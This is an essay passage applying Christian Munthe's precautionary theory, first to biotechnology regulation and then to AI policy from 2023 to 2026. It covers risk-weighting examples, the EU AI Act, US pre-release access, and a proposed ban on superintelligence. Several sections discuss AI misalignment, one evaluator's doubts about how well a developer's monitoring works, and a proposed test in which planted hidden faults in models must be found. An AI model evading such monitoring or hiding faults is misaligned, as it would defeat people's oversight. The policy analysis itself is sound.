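Some people would also object to weighing benefits in this way. The ECNH describes deontological theories of risk, which base ethics on duties to individuals. Under these theories, a benefit to some people cannot make up for an unreasonable risk to others. Someone who holds such a theory would start with the people at risk. Munthe's order might still be a quick way to reject pointless products, but a large benefit would not justify a dangerous one.

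### Five regulatory instruments

Munthe distinguishes five instruments, which a government can combine in one policy.

| Instrument | What it covers | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-review | Individual applications above the entry threshold | Risks and benefits vary from one use to another |
| Moratorium | A whole class above the threshold | Knowledge gaps are drastic, but research can narrow them |
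| Unlimited ban | A whole class above the threshold | The risks are known to be very serious and the benefits slight, or even research is too dangerous |
| Temporary permission | A whole class below the threshold | There is little sign of danger, but knowledge may change |
| Unlimited permission | A whole class below the threshold | The risks are minor and well understood |

Pre-review allows the most nuance. Reviewers can ban an application, approve it outright or for a limited period, or postpone it and require more research. They can also attach conditions, such as monitoring, inspections or physical barriers. Munthe warns that conditions have drawbacks of their own. Making a GM crop sterile makes it less likely to spread, but farmers can then no longer save seed from their harvest, and only those who can afford new seed every year will benefit. If the crop was meant to reduce pesticide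 use on as many farms as possible, the safety measure removes part of the reason for approving it.

Munthe expects few classes of biotechnology to justify a moratorium or an unlimited ban. Scientists themselves called for the field's best-known moratorium in 1974, on some experiments with recombinant DNA, the first method of splicing genes. In 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety guidelines. A United Nations biodiversity meeting considered and rejected a worldwide ban on gene drives in 2016. The ECNH also prefers a temporary prohibition when nobody knows whether present fears will last, and suggests considering bans limited to certain places or uses.

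When a moratorium comes up for reassessment, regulators may extend it, move to pre-review or impose an unlimited ban. Munthe argues that they cannot keep delaying for research indefinitely, because at some point people will know as much about the technology as they knew about others when regulators agreed to assess them. Regulators must then make a decision, though they need not approve the technology. His 2019 proposal fixed end points in advance, whereas this one depends on how regulators have treated other technologies. This standard works well for a new crop, which regulators can compare with hundreds of earlier ones, but it helps little with a technology unlike any before it.

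An unlimited ban may extend to products made with the dangerous technology, if selling them would keep the technology commercially viable. Even such a ban can be revised, because new evidence may show that the danger was smaller than people thought, or the safer alternatives may disappear. Munthe says little about choosing between the two kinds of permission, but a time limit at least means that regulators must review the permission.

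### Judging the policy as a whole

Many serious risks build up from contributions that are harmless on their own. Regulators who license medicines one at a time can miss the combined effect of antibiotics that end up in the environment and help bacteria become resistant. Those who assess herbicide-tolerant crops one at a time can miss the resistant weeds that appear after years of using the same herbicide over a large area. Munthe therefore treats precaution as a public good, a shared benefit that individuals cannot secure alone.

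Munthe judges a policy by the overall price of precaution it sets, not by whether each decision in it is correct. The policy may include taxes and subsidies as well as prohibitions. It may ban nearly all forms of a very uncertain technology even if some uses would be defensible.

Some invented figures show how this could be reasonable. Suppose companies propose 100 uses of a technology. Ten are good and would each bring a benefit of 10, while the other 90 would each do harm of 5. Reviewers judge any given use correctly 80% of the time, so they approve eight good uses and 18 bad ones:

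8 × 10 − 18 × 5 = −10.

A ban scores 0, which is better, although it blocks all ten good uses. If research raises the reviewers' accuracy to 90%, they approve nine of each kind:

9 × 10 − 9 × 5 = 45.

Review is now better than the ban. The argument for banning a whole class therefore weakens as regulators learn to tell good uses from bad. A government that relies on this argument has a reason to fund the research that would make the ban unnecessary.

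### The liberty objection

Critics such as Cass Sunstein argue that a government acting on the precautionary principle would restrict individual liberty too much. Munthe replies, following Hansson, that most people already accept harm to others as a reason to limit liberty, and that imposing an unjustified risk on others can be a similar reason. For example, the police may stop a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. Drug safety rules and measures against infectious disease also restrict people before anyone has shown that those people would have caused harm.

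The reply refutes the claim that governments must wait for actual harm. But it covers only *unjustified* risks, and Munthe and Sunstein disagree about which risks those are. Someone who gives extra weight to possible harms will judge more risks unjustified and will accept more restrictions.

It is also less convincing when a risk comes from many people. A drunk driver endangers particular people, while one farmer who plants a herbicide-tolerant crop makes almost no difference to weed resistance. Munthe concedes that precaution may impose losses on individuals without preventing a comparable loss for anyone in particular. To justify restricting the farmer, he must appeal to the public good, just as a government can tax someone whose payment would hardly be missed. The ECNH adds that restrictions must go no further than necessary. A tax on the herbicide, for example, would leave the farmer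 more freedom than a ban on the crop.

### Precaution across borders

The main risks of biotechnology come from its use throughout the world, so one country's rules may hardly affect them. Munthe warns that national policies can each look reasonable but together be too cautious or not cautious enough. If 20 countries each allow a small release of the same organism, the combined release may be far larger than any of them would have accepted. If they all ban field trials, each expecting the others to run them, nobody learns whether the organism is safe.

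Munthe holds that people in dire circumstances may take more risks and that those who are better off should pay for caution, and he applies this view to countries. Richer countries could fund safer solutions abroad, or host risky technologies that developing countries need. Hosting makes sense if a rich country has better laboratories and inspectors, but it moves the danger to people who may gain nothing from the technology. Their government would have to persuade them to accept it, so paying for a safer solution may be easier to defend.

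States struggle to agree on international rules because they guard their sovereignty. Once they have an agreement, they hesitate to improve it in case it falls apart, which helps to keep outdated rules on GM organisms in place. Munthe advises states to develop their rules together and adjust them to what other states do, but he does not say whether to tighten or relax them. If a neighbour releases gene-drive insects freely, a country could tighten its own rules to reduce the total risk. It could also relax them, on the grounds that they are as burdensome as before but now protect almost nobody.

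## Munthe's tests applied to AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

Munthe appears to have published no academic work since 2020 on how governments should regulate AI. The list on the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe* page includes two columns about AI in the Swedish magazine *Alba*, titled in English translation "What will we live on when the machines do everything?" (2024) and "The AI companies are common thieves, but it's worse than that!" (2025). Judging by the titles, neither column seems to be about precaution. The university's English profile of Munthe, as of December 2026, covers precaution, biotechnology and medical ethics but does not mention AI.

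Munthe's main academic work on AI is *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), written with the philosopher Dorna Behdadi. It concerns artificial moral agents, machines that can do wrong and might be responsible for it. Some philosophers think that only a conscious, rational and free being can be a moral agent. Others require only that a machine interacts with its surroundings, can change itself without immediate outside influence, and adapts to the results. Behdadi and Munthe argue that this dispute gives no practical guidance. They would ask instead how far people should include machines in practices such as assigning responsibility, and they think the answer depends partly on the value of a machine's task and the harm it may do to others. They add that a machine may need a dangerous degree of autonomy to be useful, for example in the military.

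The article also covers the "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine does wrong but is not itself responsible, and its maker could not have predicted what it would do. Munthe's account of negligence suggests a partial answer, because a company could be at fault for releasing a machine it knew too little about, even if it is not at fault for each thing the machine does later. But Behdadi and Munthe don't draw this conclusion, and they propose no regulation. Verdicts on particular AI policies are therefore extensions of Munthe's theory, and he might reject them.

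### How long to study a model before release

In this invented example, a new AI model would bring 20 units of benefit in its first year and carries a 1% risk of a loss of 1,000 units. Six months of study would itself subtract 1 unit, halve the first-year benefit and cut the risk to 0.2%. A full year of study would subtract 2 units, remove the first-year benefit and cut the risk to 0.1%. The table gives each option's score under risk neutrality, with double weight on harm, and under risk neutrality with a loss of 1,000,000 units.

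| Option | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1,000, harm counts double | Loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 10,000 = −9,980 |
| Study for six months | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 | 10 − 1 − 2,000 = −1,991 |
| Study for a year | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | 0 − 2 − 2 = −4 | 0 − 2 − 1,000 = −1,002 |

A risk-neutral regulator would release the model now, but one who counts harm double would wait six months. The six-month delay becomes the better choice once the weight of evil exceeds 1.375, which is fairly small. Waiting a full year is the best of the three options only at a weight above 11.

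The size of the loss matters in the same way as the weight, because the formula multiplies the two. Under risk neutrality, immediate release is best for a loss below 1,375, waiting six months is best for a loss between 1,375 and 11,000, and waiting a year is best for anything larger. People who disagree about AI often disagree about the worst case by much more than the eightfold difference between those thresholds. If one person is thinking of a costly cyberattack and another of human extinction, it hardly matters to their disagreement whether harms should count 1.3 or 1.5 times as much as benefits.

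At a loss of 1,000,000, the longest delay is the best option at any weight Munthe would accept, and an even longer one may be better. If each further year of delay uses up 22 units (2 for study and 20 in lost benefit) and halves the remaining risk, waiting is worthwhile until the end of the sixth year. In practice, nobody knows how fast research would reduce the risk.

The scores also leave out benefits after the first year. All three options would still bring these benefits, but a permanent refusal would lose them. With a loss of 1,000,000, release after a year's study beats permanent refusal only if the later benefits exceed 1,002 units, or about 50 years of use at the same rate.

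### What a study could find out

A delay is useful only if researchers can learn something from it, and an assessment from October 2026 raises doubts about whether they can. Anthropic had said that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their makers did not intend. The evaluation group METR (2026) examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker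 than the public evidence suggested.

In Munthe's terms, this is an important knowledge gap, although the best available guess is reassuring. The reassurance depends on limits that developers are trying to overcome, so a regulator could reasonably accept METR's conclusion about the models of July 2026 and still refuse to apply it to their successors.

Weak methods do not always favour a delay, however. Suppose that six months of study in the example would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.8%. The delay would then score 10 − 1 − 8 = 1, against 10 for immediate release. If harm counted double, the delay would score −7 and immediate release 0. A regulator who thinks the tests reveal little therefore has less reason to order a short round of testing, and more reason either to pay for better tests or to keep the model off the market until they exist.

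### Whether life without stronger AI is good enough

Munthe prefers to give harm more weight when people already have a good-enough option. In the example, a regulator might count harm double and wait six months if life with existing models is good enough. Otherwise, the regulator might count harm and benefit equally and allow the model's release now.

For someone who uses AI to write reports or plan holidays, existing models are probably good enough, and a slightly better one is worth little extra risk. The case for haste is stronger in medicine. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says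 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

Binding is an early step towards a drug, and most of the wait for a new medicine comes later, in trials. Still, if a drug depends on a stronger model, delaying the model by six months could delay the drug by up to six months, and some patients don't have that long. They are like the patient with no existing therapy, for whom Munthe would accept more risk. But specialised biology models usually do this kind of work, and they also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates in OpenAI's experiment, so only what the general model adds to them counts as its benefit.

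The risks would also fall on people who stand to gain less. A patient may accept a dangerous drug for themselves, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who were content with what they had. Munthe's theory has no rule for adding up these different positions. It does support looking for a precaution that sacrifices less, such as letting medical researchers use a model under supervision while delaying its general release. This would keep much of the medical benefit, though it would still expose everyone to whatever the model might do in the laboratory.

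### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act combines several of Munthe's instruments. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most other uses face few or no special duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's dangers and report serious incidents.

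The risk classes fit Munthe's demand for technology-neutral rules fairly well, because they depend mainly on what people do with a system. The compute threshold fits less well, because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Munthe would exempt a technology only if its risks and benefits are very well known, and a model just below the threshold is no better understood than one just above it. The threshold is less arbitrary because the European Commission can classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a larger one does not. A simple threshold is also defensible on Munthe's terms, since crossing it leads to closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

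The Act's main drawback is the cost of compliance, though some products also reach Europeans late. It has no end date, which is fine for a standing system of rules as long as officials update the threshold. More seriously, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. They note that it requires a way to stop certain systems safely, but consider the effectiveness of this requirement debatable. Their criticism seems right about the risk classes but a little harsh on the systemic-risk rules, since the Act's preamble mentions problems of controlling models. Even so, developers assess their own general-purpose models and do not need approval before release. If METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods apply to other companies too, self-assessment is a weak form of review for the most dangerous models.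 European law also can't do much about an accident with a model that a company never offers in Europe.

### Access before release in the United States

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials have acted as though there were one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

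This comes closest to what Munthe calls pre-review, and it sacrifices little benefit. In the example, a 30-day wait would lose about 1.6 units of benefit. Under risk neutrality, testing would make up for that loss if it lowered the risk from 1% to about 0.84%, leaving aside the cost of the tests. A month is a short time to find out how a model behaves, but government testers may know about threats that a company doesn't.

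The arrangement does worse on consistency. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Early access is limited to 30 days, but that limit doesn't settle how long the government may keep a model off the market, or what evidence would allow it to return. Secrecy about the criteria is much harder to justify than secrecy about particular weaknesses, which might help attackers if published. The system is also voluntary, and the companies most willing to show their models to the government may not be the ones that most need checking.

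### A pause or a ban

In March 2023 an open letter asked for an immediate six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI. Druzin and colleagues observe that no pause followed. Six months is the kind of end point Munthe recommends, but setting a date doesn't determine what people should have learned by then.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It combines an unlimited ban with a moratorium, and Munthe's theory treats the two differently.

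Few people on either side think the benefits of superintelligence would be slight. To meet Munthe's conditions for an unlimited ban, supporters would therefore have to argue that building it is too dangerous even as an experiment. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk would support them if it is even roughly right. They could also cite METR's doubts to support Munthe's argument for banning a whole class when reviewers cannot tell good uses from bad. Although those doubts count against a short delay, they favour a longer halt, provided researchers use the time to develop better tests.

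A moratorium needs less proof, because a drastic knowledge gap is enough to justify one if research can narrow the gap. The pause would have to allow that research, some of which may require advanced models. It is harder to decide when the pause should end. Comparison with earlier technologies is little help, so a government could try a practical test. One team would plant hidden faults in models, a second would look for them, and the pause would end once the second team reliably found, say, 95%. This would at least give researchers a definite goal, though planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

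The ban would mean giving up a lot, including any benefits to medicine and science and any protection that AI might offer against other disasters, which Munthe mentioned in 2015. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, its entry threshold is too low, and people would lose tools they already use, with little gain in safety if METR is right about current models. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That would sacrifice less because it would leave more of today's uses alone, but inspectors would have to distinguish an AI that improves its successor from one that merely helps an engineer write code.

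### Rivals who do not stop

The usual objection to all these measures is that they bind only some developers. If a careful company waits, a less careful one may develop the same technology first. Druzin and colleagues describe a race that has become geopolitical since the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max appeared.

The example shows when this objection works. Suppose that a rival has a model with the same benefits and a 1% risk of the same loss of 1,000, and that having both models brings no more benefit than having one. If the rival will release its model whatever happens, then an immediate release by the first company adds a second risk and no benefit:

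20 − 10 − 10 = 0.

If the first company studies its model for six months, people still get the full benefit from the rival's model, and the score is

20 − 10 − 1 − 2 = 7.

So a rival's refusal to stop can be a reason to wait. But if the rival would release its model *only* when the first company waits, immediate release scores 20 − 10 = 10, while waiting still scores 7. The objection is therefore stronger when one developer's restraint gives another an opening it would not otherwise have had, and stronger still if the rival is more reckless or would use its lead to dominate others.

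A government therefore has to estimate how rivals would react, and companies have an obvious interest in saying that any restriction would let someone worse take the lead. But companies may also want help slowing down. In September 2026 Placera's *Artificiell intelligens*, a Swedish financial news page, reported that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a coordinated slowdown with other AI companies. This fits Munthe's view of precaution as a public good and his advice that states should develop their rules together. Neither covers what a state should do when others refuse to cooperate.

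### A duty to regulate and a duty to innovate

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, which they consider uncertain but not zero. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse inaction, and the right to life obliges states to take active steps against threats to life. They accept that the precautionary principle's exact legal content remains in dispute.

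If courts and governments agreed, such a duty would help with the problem of rivals, since it would apply to every state. Munthe would probably share the conclusion that states should do something. But in his theory, a risk merely above zero is not enough to justify action, since restricting AI also carries such a risk. The duty also does not specify how much regulation is enough, so a state could claim to fulfil it with a reporting requirement or with a total ban.

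Cass Sunstein, who rejects the precautionary principle in general, defends a narrower anti-catastrophe principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. People should then give special attention to avoiding the worst case, while still considering the downsides of their precautions. Munthe has no separate rule for catastrophes and weighs them in the same way as smaller risks, such as a drug's side effects.

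The difference matters because looking only at the worst case can give strange advice. In the original example, the worst outcome of immediate release is 20 − 1,000 = −980. After six months of study it is −991, and after a year −1,002, because the study has a cost and the catastrophe remains possible. Someone who wanted only the least bad worst case would never release the model or, if they had to release it, would do so at once without tests. Sunstein considers costs and the effectiveness of precautions to prevent such results, but this also moves his principle closer to Munthe's weighing. Sunstein could reply that Munthe's method needs at least rough probabilities, and that nobody has them for superintelligence.

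Business leaders promoted the innovation principle in Europe in 2013 through the European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank. They wanted officials to assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider precautionary legislation. This modest reading is compatible with Munthe's view, since he already counts lost and delayed benefits as drawbacks of precaution. A stronger reading would presume in favour of any new technology until a regulator proves it harmful. Munthe's conditions rule that out, since it would favour AI merely for being new, even when an older method might do the same job with less risk.
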